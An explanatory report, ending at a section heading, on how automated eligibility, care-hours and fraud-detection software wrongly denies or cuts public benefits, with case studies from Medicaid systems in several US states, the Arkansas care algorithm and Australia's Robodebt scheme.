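# Errors in automated public-benefit decisions: who is harmed and how staff can catch them

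## What automated benefit decisions are and how they go wrong

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a public benefit or recommends one to staff. Governments use these systems to decide who gets health cover, food aid or home care and how much, which treatments a public programme pays for, and whom to investigate for fraud. Some of this software does little more than compare an income with a limit. Newer systems use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read documents or draft questions. Mistakes harm beneficiaries, the people who receive a benefit or who apply for one and qualify. They often also harm providers, the doctors, hospitals and home-care agencies that a programme pays for care.

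Automation has reached programmes of several kinds:

- Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. States run it under federal rules. Eligibility has traditionally depended on income, household, residence and membership of a covered group, according to CHAI's *AI for Medicaid Enrollment* (2026), a guide for software developers.
- Medicare is federal health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people.
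- SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program or "food stamps", gives low-income households a monthly sum for groceries. More than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026).
- Unemployment insurance pays American workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. Roughly one in eight adults drew it in 2020, as Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, note.
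- Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of nursing, personal care and household help for older people who live at home.

### The path of an application

A woman might apply for SNAP after her employer cuts her hours. In 31 states she can use the same online form as for Medicaid, according to a survey of state officials in *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026). A bot, a program that carries out set tasks by fixed rules, may then open her case. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP, describes a bot in New Mexico that registers an application if the applicant already has a record. If she has no record, an employee registers it. The agency says federal law requires a civil servant to interview her, and the interviewer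 may notice that the form still shows her old hours.

Software compares an applicant's answers with other records, such as the wages her employer has reported. For certain SNAP renewals in Georgia, a bot fills in the case, marks each mismatch between the application and the existing record, and leaves the decision to a caseworker at the agency. The caseworker can ask whether the mismatch comes from undeclared income, an outdated record or a mix-up with someone else.

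The eligibility system then adds up income, subtracts the permitted deductions, compares the result with the limit and works out a monthly amount. Some states add another check at this point. In Michigan, staff use an AI tool to help them review SNAP cases line by line before any money goes out, Michigan Advance reported in *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). The caseworker can still compare the system's result with the documents and override it with their own. Civil servants must by law decide SNAP eligibility and amounts, although the USDA Food and Nutrition Service invites states to propose trials in which other staff decide, in *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026).

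Software carries out some steps without a pause. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, it processes periodic reports from households that declare no changes. In Texas, a bot compares SNAP cases with death records, and a perfect match for someone who lives alone triggers a notice that benefits will stop. Medicaid systems in 44 states close a case on or soon after the renewal date if no renewal information has come in. Sometimes the form has arrived but no one has opened it yet. Brooks and colleagues found that 38 states now flag papers received by any route and keep those cases from being closed, up from 33 a year earlier.

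Unemployment claims take longer to decide because the former employer can dispute them. When the claimant's and employer's accounts differ, an adjudicator, the caseworker who decides the claim, questions one or both of them. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can take weeks in Colorado.

Finally, the agency sends a notice of its decision and, if it has approved the claim, a payment. Later data can reopen the case. If SNAP records suggest that a Medicaid enrollee no longer qualifies, the state must send a termination notice at least 10 days before it closes the case. During that time the enrollee can send proof of eligibility and a caseworker can stop the closure, but only nine states allow 30 days or more for a reply. After that, an error is corrected only through an appeal or if the case happens to be sampled for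 a quality control review, in which staff re-decide finished cases by hand to estimate how many were wrong.

### What the software decides, and by what method

Benefit software makes four kinds of decision. It decides whether a person is eligible. It sets the amount of help, in money or in hours of care. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to set home-care hours, and thousands of residents lost some of theirs, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. The software also approves or refuses treatments under prior authorization, a rule that a provider must get approval beforehand to be sure of payment. Finally, it flags people for possible fraud or calculates that they owe money back.

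Each of these decisions can rest on fixed rules, a statistical score or a language model. Fixed rules are conditions that people write into code, so the same inputs give the same answer until somebody changes the code. Data matching works this way, as do assessments that award points for each need and convert the total into a level of help. Errors come from code that misstates the law, from wrong data, or from rules applied to situations they weren't meant for.

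A statistical score is an estimate based on patterns in past cases. Blake reported in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Nevada's SNAP software gives possible errors a risk score so that workers can open the most likely cases first. A score can be right on average but wrong about a particular person, and it will tend to repeat any mistakes in the past cases.

Language models generate text word by word, based on patterns in their training text. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues used one model to pick out points in an unemployment claim that needed follow-up, such as an "accusation of falling asleep on night shift", and another to draft questions about those points. A language model can misread a payslip or state a rule that does not exist, and these errors read as fluently as correct statements.

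People disagree about whether all of this counts as AI. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) apply the term even to simple rule-based software, arguing that the risks overlap: programmers can mistranslate a rule, bad data can go unnoticed, and nobody applies judgement to an unusual case. Others want software that only automates eligibility rules to be treated separately. In SNAP, the distinction affects a state's legal obligations. A state only has to notify the federal government about bots and chatbots of types the government has already accepted. For other types of AI, the state needs approval first, and must explain how it will monitor accuracy and how it will audit the software's individual actions when someone appeals.

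### Kinds of error

A wrongful denial is a decision to refuse, cut or end a benefit or treatment that a person has a right to. An improper payment is one that should not have been made or was for the wrong amount, including underpayments. Wrongly cutting a household's monthly benefit counts as both. A false alarm is a fraud or risk flag on a person who did nothing wrong. A delay is also an error, even if the eventual decision is right, because people still have to pay for rent and prescriptions while they wait.

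The USDA Food and Nutrition Service defines SNAP's payment error rate as the sum of overpayments and underpayments. Suppose a state pays out $100 million, giving some households $8 million too much and others $2 million too little. Its error rate is 10%, although the net loss to the public is $6 million. Most such errors are unintentional, so the rate does not measure fraud. It also leaves out eligible families who got nothing, whom a separate measure covers. A state that demands more proof of income may therefore stop some overpayments, turn away some eligible families, and report a lower error rate.

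Fraud control involves a similar trade-off. An agency that flags more claims catches more fraud but also flags more honest claimants, and staff have to review every flag. Evermore and Parker (2026), in *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity*, surveyed 34 state unemployment agencies and found that manual review had become the bottleneck, so better detection slows down legitimate claims when there are too few reviewers. Loose checks are also costly. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud took about 11% of the unemployment benefits that states paid during the pandemic, some $100 billion. Changing the threshold for flagging claims reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, an agency needs better information, such as more accurate wage records, or more people to review the files.

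### One fault, many cases

Suppose a state's system processes 2 million renewals in one run and a programming mistake affects 1% of them. Then 20,000 people get a wrong result at once, all in the same way. This is a system-wide fault, meaning one mistake in rules, data or code that repeats in every case it affects.

Clerks who made mistakes in 1% of cases would also make 20,000 errors, but those errors would be scattered. Some would favour the household and others would hurt it, and a colleague would often have got the same case right. A software fault may affect everyone who shares some feature, such as income from self-employment, so a system that is 99% accurate overall can be wrong every time for that group. A second caseworker who runs the case through the same system will get the same wrong answer, and a successful appeal corrects only one case, leaving the other 19,999 errors in place.

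Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban add that the causes of such failures are harder to trace than those of human errors, and that the people harmed find them harder to contest. But once programmers find the fault, a single correction can stop it everywhere, whereas retraining a thousand clerks out of a bad habit takes a long time. The agency still has to find and repay the people already harmed.

### How widely US states use these systems

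Fixed-rule software seems nearly universal, since 44 states close Medicaid cases automatically. Newer AI is less common. Brooks and colleagues counted 22 states using AI in Medicaid in January 2026. Their count treats the District of Columbia as a state and omits Florida. Fifteen states used AI for eligibility and enrolment, and 14 used it to assist the public, mostly through website chatbots. Within eligibility work, seven states used it to help staff find policy information, five to extract details such as income from uploaded documents, two to transcribe notes and hearings, and one to improve data matching. Most of these tasks provide information for a decision rather than make it, but a caseworker who relies on a misread income figure will still reach the wrong result.

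No comparable count exists for the other programmes. In SNAP, Michigan and Nevada have software that checks cases for errors, West Virginia expects to have its own fully running by early 2027, and Florida lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning. Automated fraud analysis is now common in unemployment insurance. Nevada has also bought a $2.6 million Google system for unemployment appeals, but its launch was delayed because it was not accurate enough (Associated Press, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical*, 2026). The advocacy group TechTonic Justice estimates that AI-related decisions in Medicaid reach 73 million low-income people, but it uses a broader definition that includes simple eligibility software and private insurers' treatment approvals.

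The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a federal law enacted in July 2025, is increasing the use of automated benefit decisions. From January 2027, most states must check whether adults who gained Medicaid through its expansion under the Affordable Care Act are working or doing another approved activity, or qualify for an exemption. In the 41 states that expanded Medicaid under the Affordable Care Act, these adults must also renew every six months instead of the usual 12, so a fault in the renewal software could affect the same person twice a year. The new law also requires regular checks of addresses and death records. Healthcare Dive reported that states plan to check enrollees against wage, food-aid and unemployment data to spare them paperwork. The health-policy organisation KFF found that six states were already using AI to help implement the work requirements.

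States are under financial pressure to reduce payment errors in SNAP. The federal government used to pay the full cost of benefits, but under the new law most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of that cost. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and Blake cites a Brookings Institution estimate that 35 states would owe a share at that year's rates. Because the error rate excludes wrongful refusals, the law gives states a more direct incentive to use software that finds overpayments than software that finds eligible people they have turned away.

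### The case for automating

Automation often replaces a process that already works badly. During the pandemic, some state unemployment offices received 33 times their normal volume of claims. One state thought it needed at least three times as many staff but managed to increase staffing by only 42%. Ho and colleagues report that for much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for money. Faster handling of routine cases would have spared many of them that wait and freed adjudicators to work on disputed cases.

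Human decisions are also frequently wrong. Magesh and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 40% in the federal workers' compensation system. According to Ho and colleagues, nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023 were either improper or lacked adequate notice. That figure includes denials where only the notice was inadequate, so the share of refused applicants who should have received food aid is probably lower. The length of the rules is part of the problem. Colorado's labour and employment code alone runs to nearly 400,000 words. Decisions also vary between staff. Magesh and colleagues describe a "benefits roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts. Software that treats identical cases identically is an obvious remedy for this variation, provided that its rules are correct.

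This promise may not fully hold up under careful testing. Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 SNAP cases in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than $9 a case, and the state has not disclosed how often it flags a case incorrectly. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues ran a randomized trial on real past claims, comparing follow-up questions from the model alone, from adjudicators using the model and from adjudicators working unaided. Quality reviewers judged the AI-assisted questions much better than those in the historical files, and adjudicators liked the system. But adjudicators without AI did just as well and were just as quick, perhaps because people take more care in a trial than in ordinary work. An agency that had looked only at its old files and its staff's opinions would have concluded that the software worked. The researchers did find signs that it might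 reduce differences between adjudicators.

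## Eligibility and care-hours systems: faults in rules, data and code

Treating identical cases identically helps people only if the software has the right rules and facts. Getting these right is difficult in Medicaid because the program has no single test of who qualifies. Tennessee alone has dozens of eligibility categories, according to the *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. They include children, parents, pregnant women and several groups of disabled people. Income limits and the rules on which income counts differ between categories. Someone who fails in one category may pass in another, so the software must check all of them before it refuses anyone.

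### How the software tests one person

A lawsuit in Florida produced an unusually detailed account of such a system. Florida's software runs on a mainframe from 1991, to which the state has connected more than two dozen other programs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026), it handles a family's case in these steps:

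1. The software takes in the online application, along with job and wage data from government databases. A caseworker at the agency checks the information and fills in gaps.
2. For each applicant, the software works out whose income counts. This depends largely on who is on whose tax return, so the group can differ from the people who live together. A mother and two children need three separate groups.
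3. It checks non-financial conditions such as residence, immigration status, age or pregnancy. An applicant who fails these never reaches the income test.
4. It compares the group's income with the limit for each category.
5. If the applicant's income is too high, the caseworker presses a key and the software tests for a fallback called Medically Needy. This pays for care only in months when the person has run up a set amount of medical bills.
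6. A caseworker approves, refuses or closes the case, and an overnight program assembles the notice.

Florida's policy manual describes the income test as a series of subtractions, but for most categories they amount to one comparison. The applicant passes if

countable income < category limit + standard deduction + 5% of the federal poverty level

Countable income is the group's taxable income minus pre-tax deductions such as pension contributions. Suppose the limit is $1,500 a month, the standard deduction is $100 and 5% of the poverty level is another $100. The cut-off is then $1,700. A mother who earns $1,800 and pays $150 of it into a retirement plan has a countable income of $1,650, so she qualifies. But one of Florida's wage databases shows only gross pay. If the caseworker enters the $1,800 from that database, the software will reject her application. Rechecking the arithmetic would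 not reveal the mistake, because every later calculation is correct.

Until December 2023, Florida's application form did not ask about these deductions, so applicants had to know to mention them in a comment box. The software also doubles a person's income if a caseworker records two weeks' pay as one week's, and it applies too low a limit if it counts too few people in the group. In one family's case, the state's notice listed seven people and the software had counted six, but the correct number was eight.

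Florida's software also makes such errors hard to trace. When it moves a rejected applicant on to the Medically Needy test, it deletes the calculation that led to the rejection. The underlying data stay in the system, but a caseworker later sees only the Medically Needy calculation, which shows no income limit and leaves out the deductions. To find out why the applicant was rejected, the caseworker would have to redo the original test.

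### Michigan: a disability the system missed

Marie Noon, who takes eight medicines a day for a rare inflammatory disease, applied for Medicaid in August 2025 after losing her private insurance. Michigan's Freedom to Work programme offers Medicaid to disabled adults who work, and for some disabled people the state is supposed to count only half of their earnings. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*, a KFF Health News investigation that drew on state documents and interviews, reports that the software did not register Noon as disabled. It therefore used the wrong income formula and calculated that she earned too much.

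The formula for counting earnings can affect whether someone qualifies. If a disabled worker earns $3,000 a month and the limit is $2,000, counting half of her earnings puts her $500 under the limit, while counting all of them puts her $1,000 over.

Noon received the denial notice in September 2025. It contained incorrect income information and said that she was not disabled. When she phoned the state for help, the staff knew nothing about Freedom to Work. She appealed repeatedly and paid for her medicines herself until the state approved her in January 2026.

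Anastassia Kolosova, the disability-rights lawyer who helped her, believes the state already had the information it needed to recognise the disability. Michigan declined to answer detailed questions about the case, as did Deloitte, the consulting firm that has run the state's eligibility system since 2006. The cause is therefore uncertain. The software may have failed to read a correct record, or someone may have entered the record wrongly. Kolosova's organisation hears about perhaps two or three Freedom to Work denials a month. That suggests a recurring problem, but it doesn't show how many people never called a lawyer.

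A related fault was in the order of the eligibility tests. In September 2024 a lobbyist for Michigan's mental-health providers warned a senior health official that the system was automatically enrolling disabled people in Plan First, which covers only family planning and sexual health. Many of them had long had full Medicaid because of their disability, and they lost mental-health services when they were switched. In January 2025 Michigan introduced a change it had requested from Deloitte, which stops the software from approving Plan First until it has evaluated every other option.

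Michigan denied any problem with Plan First until reporters showed officials the lobbyist's email. The state still says the change was "not to correct system errors", but it would have been unnecessary if the software had always tested for full Medicaid first. The change didn't help Noon, who applied seven months later, because testing every category in the right order doesn't work if the software has the wrong facts about the person.

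Michigan says it knows of no widespread or systemic issues with disability-based eligibility, and Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for disabled people. But enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over about four years. Robert Sheehan, who then led the state's mental-health association, considered this unusual because people mostly leave that category when they die or recover. Michigan attributes the fall to several factors, including renewals after the pandemic and moves to other categories. The total alone cannot show whether the system was at fault, because it does not separate people who no longer qualified from people the system had misclassified.

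Texas made a similar mistake in 2023 with Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome who was recovering from jaw surgery. The state enrolled her in a plan that covered only women's health screening and family planning. It confirmed the error but said that she never lost Medicaid, a claim her lawyer disputes.

### Tennessee: data that never loaded

In Tennessee, a court examined the cause of problems with a new eligibility system, built by Deloitte, that the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, launched in March 2019. The problems affected people who were receiving or had once received Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for poor people who are elderly, blind or disabled. SSI recipients get TennCare automatically, and some people who lose SSI keep their right to TennCare through special categories.

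One such category, Disabled Adult Child, covers people who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI because they started to receive Social Security payments through a parent, or because those payments rose. The state ignores this Social Security income when it decides whether they qualify. Another category, known as Pickle after a federal amendment, covers people who would still qualify for SSI if the state ignored the cost-of-living increases in their Social Security since they lost SSI. The state usually ignores much less income under Pickle.

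Michael Hill belonged in the Disabled Adult Child category, but when TennCare moved his data into the new system in January 2019, the software put him in the Pickle category instead. As in Noon's case, the wrong classification led to the wrong income formula. The system counted too much of his income, found him over the limit and started to end his cover. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024), a filing by three advocacy groups, includes the passage of the ruling about Hill.

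The software failed to load the markers that identify people in these categories. Until 2020, staff had to look for the markers in a separate data feed, and they did so inconsistently. TennCare did not properly load the markers for disabled adult children and for disabled widows and widowers until April 2023, four years after the launch. A different fault led the system to deny children coverage for missing paperwork even when it found their parents eligible. TennCare corrected that fault in February 2020.

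About 80% of TennCare enrollees are children, pregnant women or parents. The SSI-related categories do not apply to them, so the system's overall accuracy could have looked good while the fault persisted. TennCare would have had to check a sample from each category separately to be sure of finding the fault.

Enrollees filed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position, in 2020. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in their favour, at least in part, on ten of 15 issues. It found that TennCare had violated disability law by failing, "through programming errors and design defects", to consistently consider every category. TennCare's notices misleadingly told people that it had considered them all. TennCare's director had blamed eligibility errors on inaccurate data, worker error or "some other systems defect", according to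 NCLEJ's *Federal court*, a news account on a legal advocacy group's website. But TennCare knew about the faults and kept ending people's cover for months before fixing them, according to the National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024).

The ruling decided only whether TennCare had broken the law. The court had postponed the question of whether the state could afford the changes that enrollees wanted. At the state's request, the court then confirmed that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment*, 2024).

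### Florida: a new law and old code

In 2021, Florida lawmakers extended women's Medicaid coverage after a pregnancy from two months to 12, and the change took effect in 2022. Jax Today's *Computer error blamed for wrongful Medicaid denials* (2024) attributes the coverage cut-offs that followed to the state's failure to update its software. But according to trial testimony, Deloitte did reprogram the system, and in some cases the software went back to allowing only two months.

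The state knew about the fault by April 2023, the month it began rechecking the eligibility of more than four million people because a pandemic rule against removing anyone from Medicaid had just ended. Deloitte did not make its change until April or May 2024. Upturn and its partners point out that the change only displayed the date the pregnancy had ended. Caseworkers still had to notice the date and extend the cover by hand.

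This fix was fragile, partly because Florida assigns caseworkers at random, so a different person usually handles each review. Reviews are also frequent, because any application for food aid triggers a new Medicaid check and households generally have to renew food aid every six months. A call-centre supervisor told one mother that a caseworker had forgotten the manual step and that the same thing would probably happen at her next food-aid renewal. The supervisor added that she might prefer not to renew food aid if she wanted to keep Medicaid.

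The system also could not load more than 24 rows of a person's history, so it might miss information showing that a pregnant woman or new mother was entitled to cover. Deloitte fixed this in November 2023, but its manager for the Florida system, Harikumar Kallumkal, testified that he did not know how many people had lost cover.

Nobody has published a reliable count of the women whom Florida wrongly cut off. KFF Health News' *Florida's Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* cites an estimate from a court filing that the state had removed 19,802 women from pregnancy coverage by March 2024. The estimate may include women whose 12 months of coverage had ended, and it leaves out women whom the state removed over paperwork. Mandi Rokx may have been one of these. Her coverage ended on 31 May 2024, when her baby was about three months old, because she had supposedly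 not completed her renewal. The state says its staff corrected cases by hand until the software was ready.

These facts emerged in Chianne D. v. Harris, a lawsuit that challenged Florida's termination notices rather than its code. Four mothers described repeated errors at the trial. Lily Mezquita's family wrongly lost Medicaid at least four times in about a year, according to *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers on the mothers' side. Another mother's one-year-old lost coverage because the state had apparently not counted everyone in the household, and the state repeated the mistake after she sued.

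Florida argued that these were four cases out of four million. The judge replied that the evidence about how the state makes its decisions had convinced her that "a significant risk of error exists throughout the process", a conclusion that does not depend on the number of witnesses. Neither figure gives an error rate, because lawyers selected the four families and nobody had checked how many of the four million decisions were right.

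In January 2026 the court found the notices unconstitutional and barred Florida from ending coverage for families, children and pregnant women over income until it had fixed the notices. It also ordered the state to send proper notices to roughly 500,000 people who had lost coverage and not regained it (WLRN, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the decision on 4 November 2026 (National Health Law Program, *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*). Before it cuts people off, Florida must now tell them which income figures it used (Venkatasubban, 2026, *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*). Those figures should help families spot a wrong income or household size, but the injunction does not require Florida to repair the software that produces them.

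### Texas: forms that nobody had processed

There is a published count of wrongful cut-offs for Texas, but not for Florida. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in July 2024 that errors in Texas's eligibility system had removed about 100,000 eligible people from Medicaid. The figure came from the federal Medicaid agency, which investigated after outside groups warned it. According to Upturn and its partners, the system miscalculated how long some women's cover lasted after childbirth, much as Florida's did. It also removed people who had returned their renewal forms, because nobody had processed the forms yet.

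Software that closes cases automatically may close one wrongly even when it follows its instructions exactly. If staff fall behind with the post, it treats enrollees whose replies haven't been processed as if they had never replied. Legal-aid lawyers in Texas also describe an online portal that rejects documents, or accepts them but doesn't pass them on, so caseworkers can't find them. The lawyers' examples come from people who sought help, so they show that these failures happen but not how often.

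One disabled client's case shows that staff may be unable to correct an error even after they recognise it. In February 2023, an automatic update of the federal poverty levels moved her from a programme that pays the Medicare costs of people with low incomes to one that required her to pay her own co-payments. The agency's staff admitted the mistake at a hearing in June, and the hearing officer gave the agency ten days to restore her cover. For months, staff told her lawyer that computer problems and pending repair requests were preventing this, and the cover did not return until November. Two months later, another automatic update removed her from the programme again.

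### Arkansas: the care-hours algorithm

Medicaid also pays for carers who help disabled people wash, dress and eat at home, and some states use software to decide how many hours each person gets. The Arkansas algorithm used the answers from a nurse's assessment to place each person in a group with supposedly similar needs, and the group determined the person's hours.

This method is very sensitive to answers near the boundary between two groups. Suppose one group gets 40 hours of help a week and the next gets 32, and a person's place depends on whether she needs full help with eating or only some. If two nurses judge this differently, she gains or loses eight hours a week while her needs stay the same. An answer that doesn't affect the grouping makes no difference at all, even if it describes something that takes a carer an hour a day. Such results can occur when the code works exactly as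 its designers intended, so testing the code for bugs would not reveal them. The agency would have to compare the hours with what people actually need. (Australia's Support at Home programme also relies on an algorithm to turn assessments into levels of help.)

Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm, told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, and that for more than a year and a half nobody on its staff could explain how the algorithm worked. He worked it out himself and concluded that it allocated care in "patently absurd ways". De Liban was the state's opponent in court, but if his account is right, no one at the agency could have told a patient why her hours had fallen or checked whether the result made sense.

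### More renewals and a work test from January 2027

The federal law of July 2025 will put more cases through these systems. It requires adults in the Medicaid expansion group to complete at least 80 hours a month of work or another approved activity. They must also renew their coverage every six months, starting with renewals due on or after 31 December 2026. Stricter SNAP work rules began to take effect in 2025.

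If each renewal carries a 1% risk of a wrongful cut-off, two renewals a year bring the annual risk to about 2%. New mothers in Florida faced this added risk when their food-aid renewals kept reopening their Medicaid cases. The work test will also require facts that eligibility systems have not needed before, such as monthly hours of work or study.

Many of the new restrictions do not apply to disabled people, but the software can exempt only those it identifies as disabled. A mistake like the one in Noon's case could therefore subject a disabled person to a work test that Congress did not intend for them. KFF Health News cites projections that about 7.5 million people will lose Medicaid and 2.4 million will lose SNAP by 2034 because of the changes. These projections include people whom the law deliberately excludes, so they do not measure error.

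States are paying Deloitte, Accenture, Optum and other companies millions of dollars to adapt the systems. This work will probably compete with repairs. Even before Congress passed the law, requested changes in Texas waited for years, according to KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*. Staff there were using 45 temporary workarounds in 2023, one of them nearly 14 years old. Georgia asked for 35 changes that year, which Deloitte estimated would take more than 104,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

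### Whether the state or the contractor answers for errors

Deloitte dominates the market for state eligibility systems. Pradhan and Liss (2024) found in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* that the 25 states that had awarded it eligibility contracts had 53 million Medicaid enrollees in April 2023. Deloitte says that the states own the systems, make the policy and direct the operation. "They're not Deloitte systems," said Kenneth Smith, the executive in charge of this work. The company also points out that millions of people receive benefits through the systems every day.

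State officials decide policy, and a contractor that follows a wrong instruction has not made a coding error. But states depend on the contractor's knowledge. Michigan's auditor found in 2010 that the state could not run its system independently because the contractor had not passed on the necessary skills. The state says it now can. Matt Salo, former head of the national association of Medicaid directors, says contractors are "running circles around the state capacity".

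Much of the dispute is about what counts as a "defect". Deloitte says it repairs defects without charge. A state that wants anything else must submit a change request, which usually costs money and uses hours from a yearly allowance. The distinction is unclear. Kallumkal testified that the loss of Florida's 12-month cover was not a defect, although Deloitte fixed it for free. In Kentucky, a system problem contributed to Beverly Likens losing Medicaid in June 2023 and blocked her new application. The state called the problem a "limitation of the system", paid $522,455 for a two-stage change and introduced the first stage ten months after she lost her cover. A lawyer had got her benefits back much sooner, but other applicants could have run into the same problem in the meantime.

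The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing Medicaid eligibility systems and 75% of the cost of running them, so federal taxpayers pay most of the cost of these changes. Jamie Perkins, who worked on Colorado's Medicaid letters until 2021, called the arrangement a "perverse reward system" in which the state paid Deloitte to fix problems the company had created. Colorado says its contract now covers faults the contractor causes. Tennessee raised the maximum it could pay Deloitte for extra changes from $103.6 million to $417 million over four years. The state says this paid for modernisation and new federal requirements, and that it does not pay for vendor errors. Outsiders can't tell how much of the money went on repairs without knowing what each change was for.

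The same mistake can also appear in more than one state. Tennessee's system reused the framework and basic rules of Georgia's, and both Florida and Texas miscalculated cover after childbirth. Yet Deloitte handles repairs state by state. Smith argues that the systems are so customised that a change in one state "likely has absolutely nothing to do with another state". Upturn, the National Health Law Program and the Electronic Privacy Information Center disagree. In a January 2024 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, they said Deloitte should look for known errors in its other systems. Smith called the allegations "without merit". Similar errors do not prove that two states share faulty code, but checking other states for a known error would probably take little effort compared with the harm of leaving it in place.

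Enrollees in Tennessee and Florida sued state officials, not Deloitte. The Tennessee court treated the software's faults as TennCare's own failure to consider every eligibility category. A state can't transfer its duties under Medicaid law to a supplier, but it can negotiate a contract requiring the supplier to pay for errors.

Florida's Medicaid notices show how much the state's priorities matter. After enrollees sued in 2023, the state asked Deloitte what it would take to change the notices. Deloitte estimated 28,000 hours, more than twice the 12,600 that Florida set aside each year for all revisions, and later offered a narrower version that would take 12,000. The state had scheduled new notices for the last year of a six-year, $183 million modernisation project. *Florida said it couldn’t fix confusing Medicaid notices* (Venkatasubban, 2026) reports that Florida needed only months to make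 the change once the court ordered it in January 2026.

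## Fraud and debt systems: false accusations

Fraud and debt systems can affect older payments than eligibility software can. An agency may demand back money that a person received and spent years ago. It may also impose a penalty or record a finding of fraud that later appears in background checks.

Fraud and debt systems start from a sign that something might be wrong. In data matching, the sign is a discrepancy, such as the tax office and the benefit agency having different income figures for the same person. In risk scoring, it is a resemblance to past fraud cases. A discrepancy may mean that someone hid a job, or that an employer reported wages for a whole year while the agency counts them by the fortnight.

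A caseworker could check whether someone was overpaid by reading the file and phoning the employer. That takes time, so some agencies have instead asked the person to explain and treated silence as an admission. This shifts the burden of proof from the agency to the person, who often needs payslips from a job they left years before to show they were not overpaid.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

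Even accurate software can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. For example, an agency might receive 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. If its software catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones.

- Correct flags: 2,000 fraudulent claims × 90% = 1,800
- False alarms: 98,000 honest claims × 5% = 4,900
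- Share of flagged people who are innocent: 4,900 ÷ 6,700 = 73%

This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among honest people produces many false alarms. If 20% of claims were fraudulent, the same software would produce 18,000 correct flags and 4,000 false alarms, and only 18% of flagged people would be innocent. A supplier might test its software on a sample in which half the claims are fraudulent. Only about 5% of flagged people would then be innocent, and the agency could learn very little from that figure about what to expect from real claims.

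The harm depends on what the agency does with the 6,700 flags. If staff check each one properly, 4,900 honest people face some questions and perhaps a delay. If the agency treats a flag as proof, it punishes all 4,900.

### Australia: how averaging created debts

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began a programme to recover money from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. The programme became popularly known as Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, explains how the programme differed from earlier practice.

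The department had compared its records with tax data for years, but it used to treat a mismatch as a reason to open the file. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details of each payment. Robodebt was supposed to deal with 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible. It worked like this:

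1. The department obtained the wages that employers had reported to the tax office for each person.
2. Software compared them with the wages the person had declared when claiming benefits.
3. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain.
4. If the person did not reply, agreed with the tax figure or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given. This period was often the whole year, even for someone who had worked for only part of it.
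5. The software calculated how much benefit the person should have received on that averaged income, and treated anything above it as a debt.
6. The department demanded the money, in many cases with a 10% penalty. It could take the money out of current benefits or a tax refund, or send debt collectors.

A hypothetical example shows how the fourth step could produce a false debt. A man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, A$26,000 in total, and has no work for the other 13. He claims benefits only while he is out of work, and truthfully declares no income. The software spreads his A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so he appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight he was on benefits.

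Suppose he may earn A$300 a fortnight before his benefit falls (the "free area"), and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar (the "taper"). The false debt is:

(A$1,000 − A$300) × 50% × 13 fortnights = A$4,550

A 10% penalty would add A$455. He actually owes nothing. Every figure that went into the calculation is correct, including the A$26,000 he earned that year, but the software assigned some of his wages to fortnights when he wasn't working. If his employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have counted the wages only in the fortnights he worked, and no debt would have appeared.

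The department had evidence of this problem before the scheme started. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). This figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to stop the department from using averages without other evidence.

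### Why so few people corrected the figures

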